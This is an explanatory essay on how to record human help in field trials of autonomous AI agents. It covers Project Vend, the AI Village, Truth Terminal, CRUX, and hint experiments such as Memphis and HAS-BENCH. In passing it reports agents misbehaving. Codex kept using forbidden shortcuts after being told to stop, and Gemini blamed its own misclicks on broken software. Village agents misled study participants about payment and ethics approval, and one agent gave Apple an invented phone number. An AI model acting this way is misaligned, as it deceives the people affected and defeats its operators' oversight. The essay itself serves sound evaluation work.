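# Recording human help in field trials of autonomous AI agents

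## Where people enter a trial of an autonomous agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as clicking a button or sending an email, sees the result and chooses again, sometimes for weeks. Since 2024, companies, charities and individual artists have used these agents to run shops, raise money for charity, post on social media and publish software. In these trials, which are often called autonomous, people also restocked shop shelves, wrote to confused agents, restarted crashed software and picked which outputs the public saw. How much of a result can be credited to the agent depends on what those people did.

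### Agents, scaffolds and four trials

The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompt, the tools, the memory and the loop that keeps it running. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes one example. The server sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation and tools, its own notes, and the latest messages and actions. The model replies in a fixed format that names a tool, for instance a click at certain coordinates. The server carries out the click, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the model to write notes to keep, and a new session starts from those notes. A person can intervene at any of these points by rewriting the description, adding a tool, posting a message or restarting the loop after it stops.

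A field trial runs an agent in a real setting, with real people, money or websites, for days or longer. The operator is the person or team that sets up the agent, watches it and can change it during the trial. Four field trials come up repeatedly in discussions of agent autonomy.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The prompt, which appears in Willison's June 2025 blog post *Project Vend*, told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* charts the shop's finances from 13 March to 17 April 2025. A second phase with newer models followed later that year.

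AI Digest, a charity, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. More than 15 agents now take part. Each has its own computer, and all of them are in group chats. The operators usually set a new goal each week, such as organising a park clean-up or competing to sell merchandise.

Truth Terminal is an account on X that the New Zealand researcher and artist Andy Ayrey set up for a model he had fine-tuned (trained further on his own material). It became famous in 2024, when traders created a cryptocurrency token based on its posts. *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human* reports that Ayrey calls it an "experiment in autonomous AI". However, the interviewers in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* said it had limited autonomy to post and called Ayrey its "human operator".

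CRUX, a research project with a core team mostly at Princeton University, ran the trial with the narrowest task. Its agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent spent most of the run waiting ten days for Apple's decision.

### Why the result is not enough

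A trial that lasts weeks usually happens once, and nobody can repeat it exactly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ends the run. It then finishes unaided with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a person can repair one mistake, but no more, the chance of finishing rises to about 74 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A reader who saw only the finished app could not tell whether a person had helped.

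Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent acted at all. When the investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal bitcoin in 2024, the Daily Dot could not establish whether or how the agent was using the wallet. Someone moved most of the money on through other wallets. These facts are consistent with either the agent or its creator, Andy Ayrey, having received the grant.

Failures can also mislead, because an agent may stop at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) or lose its server, and neither has much to do with whether it can build an app. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want operators to step in at such obstacles, but they warn that without careful documentation "headline results can overstate agent autonomy".

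A one-word label for the human role can leave out work that people do while the agents are running. In a survey of ten evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues label the human role in the AI Village "setup-only", but by Binksmith's account the Village's operators send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, and from April to August 2025 any viewer could write to the agents. They label the role in Project Vend "monitoring", but Andon Labs employees also filled the shelves.

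### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is any human act after the start of a run that changes what the agent knows, can do or gets done.

The words "after the start" separate interventions from setup. Before the CRUX run, the team spent about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees on the agent's virtual machine, logging and accounts, and held two dry runs to find faults. None of this is an intervention, but it is human labour and a full account of the trial should include it. To make the distinction, the operator has to fix a starting point. Village agents keep their memories from one goal to the next, so a Monday message with a new goal is setup if the run is one week long, and an intervention if the run covers everything since April 2025. The line is less clear in Project Vend. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) that there was no clean break between the phases,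 because it kept changing the architecture throughout. Customer-tracking software would have been setup on the opening day, but it is an intervention if it arrives while the shop is trading.

Watching the agent doesn't count as help either, because it changes nothing. A Social Science Research Council primer, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight of agents into knowledge of the system, observation, control and timely intervention. A person can have the first three throughout a trial without ever intervening. It is still worth recording who was watching and how often, since a record of "no interventions" means little if nobody looked. The CRUX team checked its agent daily but discovered only in a later review that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number.

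The definition needs an explicit exception for ordinary customers and readers. Otherwise it would include every sale, because an order changes what a shopkeeping agent knows. The exception should cover what anyone doing the same work would encounter in that setting, such as people buying, haggling, complaining or replying to a post. For example, Anthropic's employees talked the shop agent, which the company nicknamed Claudius, into many discounts. They were acting as customers, though unusually mischievous ones, so the exception applies. It no longer applies once an outsider starts doing part of the agent's job.

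Recruiting human helpers is an awkward case. The essay *My pitch for the AI Village* treats this ability as worth testing, since agents can recruit people in real life but not in most benchmarks. That seems right, and persuading a volunteer is the agent's achievement. But whatever the volunteer then does is still human work, and the record should show it as such.

### Three hard cases

A customer may try to correct the agent's mistake. One told Claudius that it was foolish to sell Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. Claudius did not change what it was doing, so this was only an attempted intervention. An employee also questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff. That was an intervention, though a short-lived one, because Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

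In a clearer example from the second phase, Claudius and the agent that managed it were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered in January, but dropped the plan when an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. This was an intervention because the employee supplied legal knowledge the agents lacked and changed what they did, even though the employee may have had no formal part in running the trial. Real shopkeepers also often hear useful things from customers, but a reader can only allow for that if the record gives the person's role. In Project Vend, the customers worked for one of the two companies running the trial.

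An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's approval before acting. Building the gate is part of setup, but each decision there is an intervention because the agent cannot continue without it. Apple's rules required a human to approve the release of the CRUX app, and Kapoor and colleagues counted that approval as an intervention while noting that it reflected no weakness in the agent. Approvals belong in the record along with refusals, because otherwise readers could not tell whether a person had approved every request or the gate had never been used.

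During the CRUX run, a background program of OpenClaw, the scaffold, crashed and a person restarted it. The restart counts as an intervention, whoever was at fault for the crash, because the agent would otherwise have got nothing more done. The team attributed the crash to infrastructure and acknowledged that this was a judgment call. An agent that fills its own disk can also bring a server down, and the two crashes may look identical until someone reads the logs. If a watchdog program had restarted the background program, there would have been no human act and so no intervention.

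### The kinds of help

People help agents during trials in roughly these ways:

- A steering message redirects the agent or corrects its understanding of the task. Village operators send one when, for example, the agents are confused because nobody told them how a tool works.
- A hint is information that solves part of the task. When the CRUX agent could not find its login details, a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. A hint can also come before the run, in the prompt, where it is setup but still deserves a mention.
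- A human proxy carries out physical, legal or financial steps on the agent's behalf. The Andon Labs employees who restocked the shop were proxies.
- A restart starts the agent again after a stop, from its saved state or from the beginning. A system change alters its model, prompt, tools or memory while the run is going.
- Curation is human selection among the agent's outputs, so that the public sees only some of them. Ayrey told CIP that he selects "branches" of Truth Terminal's text and steers towards novelty.
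- Approval is a person's decision at a gate. Village agents must ask before they contact people who have not written to them first, and Claudius had no payment interface in the second phase, so that a human checked every purchase.

Some interventions don't fit neatly into these categories. In a later CRUX trial, agents spent six days trying to write publishable AI research papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three interventions: a repair to a scaffold bug, a 24-hour extension of the deadline, and a request to rewrite prose that the team found inscrutable. The repair is a system change and the request is a steering message. The extension changed neither the software nor the agents' understanding of the task. It is probably a system change, since it altered the resources available to the agents, but another team could reasonably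 classify it differently.

### What to write down

Kapoor and colleagues ask operators to record "precisely when, why, and how humans step in". An intervention log also needs to show who acted and what followed. For example, Claudius promised to stop discounting but later resumed, so an entry that ended with the promise would have wrongly suggested that it had learned its lesson.

Kirgis and colleagues count three human interventions. Elsewhere they also mention providing credentials and setting up the repository as human interventions. Whether these two belong in the count depends on whether they happened before or after the trial started.

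The right-hand column below is an invented entry, from an imaginary trial in which an agent runs a bookstall for six weeks.

| Field | What it holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| When | Day of the run, start and end times | Day 12, 14:05 to 14:11 |
| By whom | The person's role and any tie to the operator | Engineer on duty, employed by the operator |
| Kind | One or more of the kinds of help | Steering message that contains a hint |
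| Trigger | A request from the agent, a person's own observation, or a schedule | The engineer saw the order in the log; the agent had not asked for help |
| Why | The reason, the likely cause and how sure the operator is | The supplier's page did not display the pack size. Probably a website fault, though the agent never checked the total price |
| What was done | The exact words or the exact change | "This supplier sells in packs of ten. You have ordered 40 books, not 4." |
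| What followed | The immediate effect and any later one | The agent cancelled the order within three minutes. On day 19 it made the same mistake with another supplier |

A complete transcript of the run is useful but doesn't replace such a log. cybertronai's *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape* examines a session in which one agent coordinated a group of others. The raw file held 192 records of the type "user", but a person had typed only 40 of them. Most of the rest were automatic reports from the worker agents. Counting every "user" record as a human message would have overstated the number of human messages almost fivefold. Transcripts can also undercount human help, since a person who refills a fridge or discards a draft may leave no trace in the file.

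## Messages to the agents in the AI Village

Messages should be the easiest kind of human help to record because they are already text. In the AI Village, they also appear in a group chat that anyone can read. But the team has given conflicting accounts of when the public could write to the agents, and neither of its two long accounts of the project includes a count of what people wrote.

### Steering, explaining and hinting

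The messages sent during the debate tournament of September 2025 are a clear example of steering. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, the agents stopped debating and began to document supposed software bugs. Adam Binksmith, the charity's founder, repeatedly told them to focus on the debates. He set no new goal and, as far as the timeline shows, didn't help with the arguments.

In the Village, the kickoff message sets the goal that the agents can then be steered towards. A late explanation of a tool counts as steering, but the log should mark it separately, because the prompt had left it out and a capable human worker would have needed the same explanation.

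A hint, unlike other steering, would save work even for an agent that already understood its goal and its tools perfectly. "Your shop's name is too long for the form" is a hint by this test, but "Go back to the debates" is not, because such an agent would already know to do that.

Real messages often mix goals with advice. The kickoff message of 2 April 2026, which AI Digest (2026) reproduces, told the agents to choose a charity and raise money for it, then recommended one that is "widely known and recognizable". The agents chose Doctors Without Borders. A kickoff message from later that month, on AI Digest's page for a goal about building interactive worlds, suggested that each agent think about how visitors would find their way around and how to test whether the world worked. Anyone who records kickoff messages only as goals will miss this advice.

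Steering can also backfire. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from summer 2025, Binksmith describes telling the agents to stop writing Google Docs for each other and use the chat instead. The agents announced a ban on Google Docs and started writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the other agents couldn't open them.

### The open chat

Viewers could still write to the agents during the Village's first goal, which was to raise money for charity. Four agents worked on it for about two hours a day. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the team's report on the goal. Viewers asked the agents for a four-day itinerary in Warsaw, maths tutoring in Spanish and an OnlyFans page, and the agents were easy to distract. The team had to introduce chat moderation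 earlier than planned.

Other people helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to, and a human had to point out that the address didn't exist and debugging wouldn't help. The staff also urged the agents to do something other than write documents and progress trackers. The $1,984 is therefore the result of work by agents, helpers and pranksters, and it isn't obvious whether the chat sped the agents up or slowed them down on balance.

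The agents' next goal was to hold an in-person event to celebrate a story they had written. Binksmith reports that they spent around 14 days looking for a venue. They had no budget but acted as if they had $2,000, and they wrote to expensive places that did not reply. A viewer suggested that emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looked like spam, so the agents adopted pseudonyms. Eventually Binksmith suggested a park. The agents quickly picked one and recruited a volunteer to read the story aloud, and 23 people came. It is hard to see how the event would have happened on time without this message from the operator, which was a hint by the test above.

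Some of the help is hard to trace. The timeline records that free pizzas appeared while the agents were trying to work out how to order them, but not who sent them. The agents also approached Lighthaven, an events venue with close ties to the AI safety community. In the comments under *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone writing on the venue's behalf said it had declined, largely because hosting the event there "felt more fake" than at a mainstream venue. A member of the Village team replied that, with the chat switched off, the agents would be very unlikely to approach Lighthaven "because there aren't humans in chat to suggest it". So the idea of asking Lighthaven probably came from a viewer too.

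The third goal, a contest to sell merchandise, began on 26 June. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes viewers who solved CAPTCHAs at the agents' request and others who gave them invented market news. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to squirrel designs after reports that squirrel merchandise stocks had risen 225 per cent. On 30 June a chat user called paleink helped Claude Opus 4 get past a "Create store" button on which it had spent over 75 minutes. The button had seemed broken because the store's name was too long. The agent opened its store and reported its first sale the same day.

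Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, and parts of it are wrong. It credits Opus with 40 orders and OpenAI's o3 with none, but Binksmith checked the shop accounts and found 24 for Opus and 8 for o3. According to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a language model writes these summaries without seeing inside the agents' computer sessions. The summaries are probably better evidence of what people typed in the chat than of what the shops sold.

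### When the chat closed

According to the AI Village team's review of 2025, published in February 2026, the chat closed midway through the merchandise goal, and July to September was a period "with no humans in chat". Four months later, Binksmith gave April to August 2025 as the period when the chat was open. Both accounts are partly right, because the chat closed twice.

AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) preserves a message that Binksmith sent to the agents on 16 July 2025. He announced the results of the merchandise contest, gave the agents a few days off and added, "We've also re-opened up the chat", so the chat must have closed before then.

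| Date in 2025 | What happened | State of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | The Village opens | Open |
| 30 June | paleink explains the problem with the store's name | Open |
| Between 30 June and 16 July | The team closes the chat during the merchandise goal | Closed; exact day missing |
| 16 July | Binksmith tells the agents that the chat is open again | Open |
| 16 to 17 July | Chat users coach the agents on shirt sizes and prices | Open |
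| 13 to 15 August | A human finds the right link to a form the agents could not share | Probably open |
| September onwards | Both of the team's accounts have the public shut out | Closed; exact day missing |

The August entry, from AI Digest's *Holiday* page for that month, is weaker than the others because the human may have been a member of staff. The July and August entries both fall in holidays between goals, so the team may have opened the chat only for these breaks. In that case, the agents worked on their summer goals without the public, as the review reports, and viewers could still write to them in August, as Binksmith reports. This is a guess, but it would explain how the two accounts could disagree without either being careless.

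The timeline has an entry for nearly every model that joined or left and for each change in running hours, but none for the chat. That is an odd gap, since closing the chat removed many potential helpers at once. Two members of a small team later gave different dates for the closure, and readers now have to work out the sequence from a remark in a holiday message. A one-line entry on the day would have been enough to settle the date.

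### Results without the public

The missing date matters most for the merchandise sales. The review lists $200 of sales among the things the agents did "with chat closed to humans", but Opus made its first sale on 30 June, while the chat was open and shortly after a viewer got its store working. Without the date the chat closed, readers can't tell how many of the remaining sales came afterwards. The $200 also matches neither the revenue nor the profit in Binksmith's final figures for the four stores, which add up to 44 orders, $979 in revenue and $255 in profit.

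The agents' next goal, in September, was to run an experiment on human subjects. They recruited 39 of the 126 participants they wanted and never built the experimental conditions they meant to compare. The operators intervened to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and approval by an ethics board. This intervention was meant to protect the participants, and it may well have made recruitment harder. It still belongs in the log, because otherwise the agents would appear to have run the experiment properly on their own.

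The Substack result is the least complicated by human help. Claude Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week, and the review mentions nobody helping with it. The review also notes that Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. Subscribing is ordinary reader behavior, so it doesn't count as an intervention, but an unknown human starting a blog would not have had these viewers as potential readers.

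The team calls all three results "almost fully autonomous". Judging by the record, that description is reasonable for the blog, tolerable for the recruitment and poor for the merchandise.

Comparing these results with the $1,984 and the 23 guests in the park would not reliably show the effect of the open chat, because the goals were different and the models improved a good deal over the year. The best comparison available is the fundraiser that the team repeated in spring 2026, with stronger models and no public chat. This time the agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total.

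*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) mostly blames a smaller human audience for the drop in donations, because the people watching had been the main source of donations in 2025. Fundraising agents had also lost some of their novelty, and these agents did most of their promotion on sites for other AIs. Tekofsky warns that the Village is a field experiment in which nobody can neatly isolate one cause. The operators' messages had also changed. Besides the advice about well-known charities, there was a directive against "unsolicited outreach to humans", which Binksmith issued during the campaign, according to a blog post by one of the agents (Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*). This directive would make it harder for the agents to raise money from strangers.

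Closing the open chat removed the agents' helpers and also donors who had enjoyed taking part, so the drop of nearly $1,500 doesn't measure how much the viewers' advice had been worth.

### A few messages a week

Binksmith's estimate of one to four steering messages a week dates from June 2026, when the agents ran for 20 hours a week. It may already be out of date, since the Village was running eight hours a day by July. (How to turn such figures into rates that allow comparison between trials is a question for the section on counting interventions.)

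Binksmith gives three reasons for writing to the agents during a goal. The team may need to pause them to repair the scaffold. The agents may be understandably confused about their environment. Or they may have drifted so far from the goal that the team wants to see how they would do if they returned to it. When agents drift like this, though, the team often says nothing because it is curious how far they will go.

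Both choices are sensible in a project meant for learning about agents, but they make a week's results harder to interpret. Suppose the agents misread a goal in two different weeks. In one week, an operator corrects them and they finish. In the other, people notice the mistake but don't step in, and the agents fail. The agents may have been equally capable in both weeks. The chat would show the correction, but not that somebody noticed the second mistake and decided to leave it. An entry reading "saw this, did not intervene" would record that decision.

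The review describes a stricter policy for July to September 2025, under which the team stepped in only to set goals, or when the agents seemed to give up or met technical problems they couldn't overcome. The timeline doesn't quite fit that policy. In the summer the agents spent two weeks writing documents about a benchmark (a standard test) of their own design until someone told them to take it, and in September Binksmith repeatedly reminded them about the debates. Both times the agents hadn't quite given up but were busy with the wrong thing, which is the third of Binksmith's reasons. The practice continued in December. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that one of the Village's creators reminded agents that most of their "bugs" were their own errors, and that they then turned to building tools.

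Readers who rely on the labels will miss most of this. The goal pages carry a standard sentence beneath the heading for the kickoff message: "Since then, they've been working almost entirely autonomously." It appears on the page for a goal that began in July 2026, AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), and on the page for the July 2025 holiday, when chat users were telling the agents which price column to edit.

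### Gemini's plea for help

In July 2025, during the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". It attributed its failures to broken software, but the team found that it was mostly clicking in the wrong places. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the staff fixed its computer and talked with it until it "felt better".

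Both the repair and the conversation were help with the task, whether or not the conversation also benefited Gemini. The repair was a system change. The conversation was steering, despite its kind tone, because it was meant to correct the agent's picture of its situation. This help could also have affected the contest. Gemini was unable to list a product for most of two weeks, yet it finished with four orders and $22 in profit. Some or all of those orders may have depended on the staff's help, but the published accounts don't give the order dates.

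In 2026 Gemini wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in its system. This time the staff asked the other agents to help it over the chat, and let them take over its computer on request. The other agents talked it out of dismantling its firewall, and after nine minutes it concluded that everything worked. The correction was still in its memory a week later. It accepted the Village's goals again, though it was no better at achieving them and now attributed its trouble to bugs.

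People noticed the problem, decided that it needed fixing, and organised the rescue, but a count of human messages would show very little of this help because agents wrote nearly all the messages in 2026. How much credit the agents deserve depends on how much people told them in the request. "Please help Gemini" leaves the diagnosis to the agents, while "Gemini keeps misclicking and thinks it is under attack" gives them much of it. The log should therefore include the exact wording of the request.

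### Emails from outside

People can still email the agents now that the chat is closed. Binksmith acknowledges that humans and outside agents sometimes send them suggestions, advice and distractions, but he says this is infrequent and the agents often don't read their email.

In December 2025 the team asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports complaints from Dan Abramov, a well-known software developer, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. The agents then began writing guidance about consent and building a prototype opt-in platform.

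The complaints changed what the agents did, but they fall under the exception for ordinary customers and readers, since anyone who sends hundreds of unwanted emails can expect some angry replies. An email from a fan explaining how to run a better campaign would be different, because the fan would be doing part of the agents' work. The December case has a further complication. The team also responded to the episode by prompting the agents not to send unsolicited messages. If that prompt arrived before the change of plan, the operators may deserve some of the credit that the summary gives to the complaints. (Approval of outgoing messages is a separate control, which a later section covers.)

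### Counting the human messages

Researchers should be able to settle much of this with the released data. AI Digest gives them access on request, after a manual review, and the website offers a daily transcript of the chat. The main table of events labels messages from agents AGENT_TALK and has a separate label, USER_TALK. Another table has about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, each with a speaker, a room and a time. AI Digest's description of the data doesn't include the number of messages from people. A researcher with access could probably count them in an afternoon, and the times of the viewers' last messages would narrow down both closing dates.

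Emails would take longer to find because they have no table of their own. A researcher would have to search the records of what agents did on their computers, which run to about 1.14 million steps.

Telling operators from viewers is harder still. Binksmith said in 2025 that the chat had no special marker for staff, and that the agents had remembered that he and his colleague Zak could often fix things. The released data omit the table of viewer accounts, so readers have only the names to go on, and these can mislead. In the summary of the July holiday, a chat user called Zaki tells Opus how to change a shirt's price, and a few lines later the same advice comes from "Zak". Zaki could be a viewer whose name the model shortened, or one of the people running the trial.

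## How much a single hint can change a result

The AI Village ran its merchandise contest only once, so nobody can say how much the viewer's hint about the store's name helped Claude Opus 4. The agent might have found the problem by itself a minute later, or it might never have opened the store. Researchers can restart a simulated task from the same point, and in one simulation a single page of advice raised an agent's score ninefold.

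### What a hint supplies

A hint can supply:

- a fact about the agent's surroundings, such as which street has the electronics shops
- a plan, meaning which steps to take and in what order
- a correction of something the agent has already done or come to believe, like the remark about the store's name
- a warning about a mistake the agent has not yet made

Facts, plans and corrections leave the agent different amounts of work. An agent that receives a fact must still work out how to use it. A plan replaces some of the agent's own judgement, which may be what the operator wanted to test. With a correction, the agent no longer has to notice that something is wrong.

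To measure a hint's effect, a researcher needs to run the same model and scaffold on the same task, from the same starting conditions, with and without the hint. The effect is the difference between the two average scores. One pair of runs is rarely enough, because an agent's results vary even under identical conditions. Field trials can rarely meet these requirements. For example, the Village repeated its fundraiser, but with different models, a smaller audience and different rules.

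### One page of advice

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) reports matched comparisons in a simulated Cairo, based on a real trial in that city. The agent manages two workers over chat and has 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as it can. A run covers two afternoon shifts, on a Thursday and a Sunday. The score is the number of acceptable lamps that reach the client's address by 17:00 on the Sunday.

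OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol simulates the workers, shops and traffic, using a file of facts about the city. Some facts, such as the stock of shops the real workers never visited, are drawn at random. A number called a seed determines each draw, so two runs with the same seed start from the same facts. The experiment used five seeds, numbered 10 to 14. With Sol as the agent, Ahmed and Khalil ran one trial per seed without the hint and one with it. With Claude Opus 5.5, they ran three of each.

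The hint was a page of 13 notes from an imaginary previous manager, added to the task before the run began. Most of the first eight were facts: which streets sell electronics, which cheap cable lets a 12-volt light run from a USB port, and how much ride apps underestimate journey times. The other five described what had gone wrong for earlier managers, who had turned down ready-made stands at 150 to 220 pounds, used the first shift only to look around, and ordered the wiring too late. Some of these warnings included part of a plan, such as leaving components with an electrician on the first day.

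The table gives the lamps delivered in each trial.

| Seed | Sol, no hint | Sol, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 7 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 7, 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 0, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 9 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 3 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 95% interval | 0.0 to 2.6 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 2.0 to 7.2 |

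Sol did better with the hint on all five seeds. If the hint made no difference, that would happen about one time in 32. Two rounds on earlier versions of the simulator gave similar results: 1.8 lamps against 10.2, and 2.4 against 11.2.

The result for Opus is much less certain. The average gain was 2.4 lamps, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.4. In the first of its three rounds, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the hint. In the second, the hint raised its average from 1.4 to 6.0. A team that ran only one round could have concluded that the hint had no effect or that it more than quadrupled output, depending on the round.

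### Which words did the work

Without the hint, Sol often refused to buy stands because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part, even though it had thousands of pounds to spend. On seed 12 it turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms within the first fifteen minutes, and on the Sunday it had the workers strap lights to water bottles. None of these lamps passed. The hint was to compare a stand's price with the whole budget. With it, Sol bought every tall stand in two districts and delivered nine lamps.

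On seed 11, Sol found the right parts and someone to wire them, but didn't order the wiring until 14:19 on the Sunday. Sol scored zero because two finished lamps were still two minutes from the client's door at the 17:00 deadline.

Ahmed and Khalil think the hint mattered most for the stands. That is plausible, but they didn't test the page with individual lines removed. The gain of 8.2 lamps is for all 13 points together, and one sentence about prices may account for much of it.

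The page was a poorer match for Opus's main problem. In 22 of the 27 Opus trials that fell short of nine lamps, the bottleneck was the number of stands. The page described stands as scarce but didn't list the other districts that had them. In one hinted trial on seed 10, Opus had 20 wired lights and no tall stand to put them on. A list of those districts might have helped Opus more than the whole page did, but nobody has tried this.

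In the body of their paper, Ahmed and Khalil write that the hint "names a nearby electrician". The page itself, which they print in an appendix, names nobody and mentions only that shop staff usually know an electrician and will tell a visitor in person. They may have meant "names" loosely, but someone who read only their summary would think the agent had received a contact, when it still had to send a worker to ask.

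### Limits of the comparison

Ahmed and Khalil revised the hint twice while testing it on Sol, and the last revision added advice about mistakes Sol had made in an earlier simulator. An operator could write a similar hint after watching a few dry runs. Opus received advice based on another model's mistakes and ran in a different scaffold, so Sol's larger gain is poor evidence that it uses advice better than Opus does.

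Sol also simulated the city and graded the lamps. Opus's unhinted scores were within the range of Sol's over the three rounds, which is some evidence that the simulation wasn't hard only for Sol. But Ahmed and Khalil used the same five seeds throughout development and held none back, so the simulator may suit those seeds unusually well.

One known error favours the hint. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promised times, while real ones were often late. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would have lowered the hinted Sol runs' results by about 0.04 lamps each, or by between 1.2 and 2.3 under a pessimistic assumption. Even the largest reduction would leave a gap of roughly six lamps. A bigger worry is that, as they acknowledge, they have no evidence that any of this applies to real workers.

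The hint also came at the start, so it was setup rather than an intervention. Advice given mid-run comes after the agent has spent time and money. On seeds 12 and 14, Sol made its decisive mistake within the first hour. But a person watching the run can address the mistake the agent has just made. Memphis doesn't show whether giving advice early or tailoring it to a mistake matters more.

### Guidance during a run

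In *Can You Train a Computer?*, machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos (writing as dimitrisp) describes asking two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a transformer that works as a simple computer. He advised them while they worked. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models. The computer's only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. The transformer receives the computer's entire memory and must produce the memory's contents after one step. Repeating this step runs a program.

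In the first round, both agents tried to train such a network and failed. Codex then put much of the logic into ordinary code around the network, which the prompt prohibited. Claude Code set the network's weights by hand, which the prompt allowed, but it used parts that a standard transformer doesn't have. Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer. Claude Code replied that it wasn't, rebuilt the network properly and passed all the tests.

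Kapoor and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, date the trial to March 2026. They call this round "fully autonomous" and report that both agents failed. Both agents did fail to train a computer, but the question about the transformer was a mid-run correction, and Claude Code produced its valid hand-built version only after that question.

In the second round, Papailiopoulos openly steered the agents. He sent Codex about 26 messages, mostly like "try a bigger model" and "don't quit until it's solved." He sent Claude Code 22 messages, some of which contained ideas. Claude Code had been treating every possible number as a separate symbol, which required a vocabulary of about 65,000. Papailiopoulos suggested splitting the numbers into bytes, which cut the vocabulary to 256. He calls this arguably "the single most important reason the training worked."

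Claude Code succeeded with a network of 4.9 million parameters, which got every one of about 3,700 unfamiliar single steps right. The network also ran programs it had never seen in training, such as division and square roots, with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. Codex never reached the required 99 per cent, and it kept using forbidden shortcuts even after it was explicitly told to stop.

The byte suggestion may not explain the whole difference, because the runs weren't matched. Codex worked with numbers up to about 8 million in size, while Claude Code's system only went up to 128, so the errors that ruined Codex's attempts couldn't occur in Claude Code's. Papailiopoulos writes that as a reviewer he would reject the comparison between the agents. He is fairly confident that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance, but he hasn't tested this. In this trial, the agent that received more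 messages got less useful help, so a message count alone is a poor measure of help.

### Tasks recovered with a person's help

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, compared solo and assisted attempts on 397 tasks in six areas: retail, telecoms, airlines, coding, research and bargaining. Five models attempted each task alone, and again with a person whom they could ask for information, feedback or approval. GPT-4.1 played the person. The rescue rate is the share of tasks failed alone that the model completes once the person takes part:

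rescue rate = (tasks failed alone but completed with a person) / (tasks failed alone)

The highest rate was 65.4 per cent, for GPT-4.1 as the agent on research tasks. It failed 26 of the 30 tasks alone and completed 17 of those 26 with help. Averaged over the six areas, the rate was 28.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, 22.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, 17.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 16 for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was 0.5 per cent, presumably because it couldn't use the help.

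The rescue rate does not count tasks that an agent completes alone but fails with human help. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded at five alone and three with a person. Two of those three were among the 26 it had failed alone, which gives a rescue rate of 7.7 per cent, but it also failed four of the five it had completed alone. A report that gave only the rescue rate would make the person's participation look mildly helpful, even though it reduced the number of successes.

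Luck can also inflate the rate. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of completing each task, with or without a person's help. Running its failures again without help would still "rescue" about a fifth of them. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per condition, at settings that reduce randomness but may not remove it. A second solo attempt at the failed tasks would have shown how much of the rate was due to luck. The researchers also excluded tasks that an agent could complete just as well without a person, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

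In one of the benchmark's tests, on 145 coding and research tasks, the simulated person volunteered relevant information at a fixed point mid-run instead of waiting for a question. GPT-4.1 completed 27 tasks that it had failed when it had to ask, but failed 13 that it had previously completed. Wu and colleagues attribute the 13 failures to advice that was too early, redundant or distracting.

The kind of help mattered as well. On tasks where the agent lacked a fact, answering its questions turned 48 per cent of GPT-4.1's failures into successes, and feedback on its work did so for 44 per cent. On tasks that needed repeated checking, the figures were 14 per cent for answers and 31 per cent for feedback. Recording both kinds of help as "human input" would hide this difference.

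### Keeping the words

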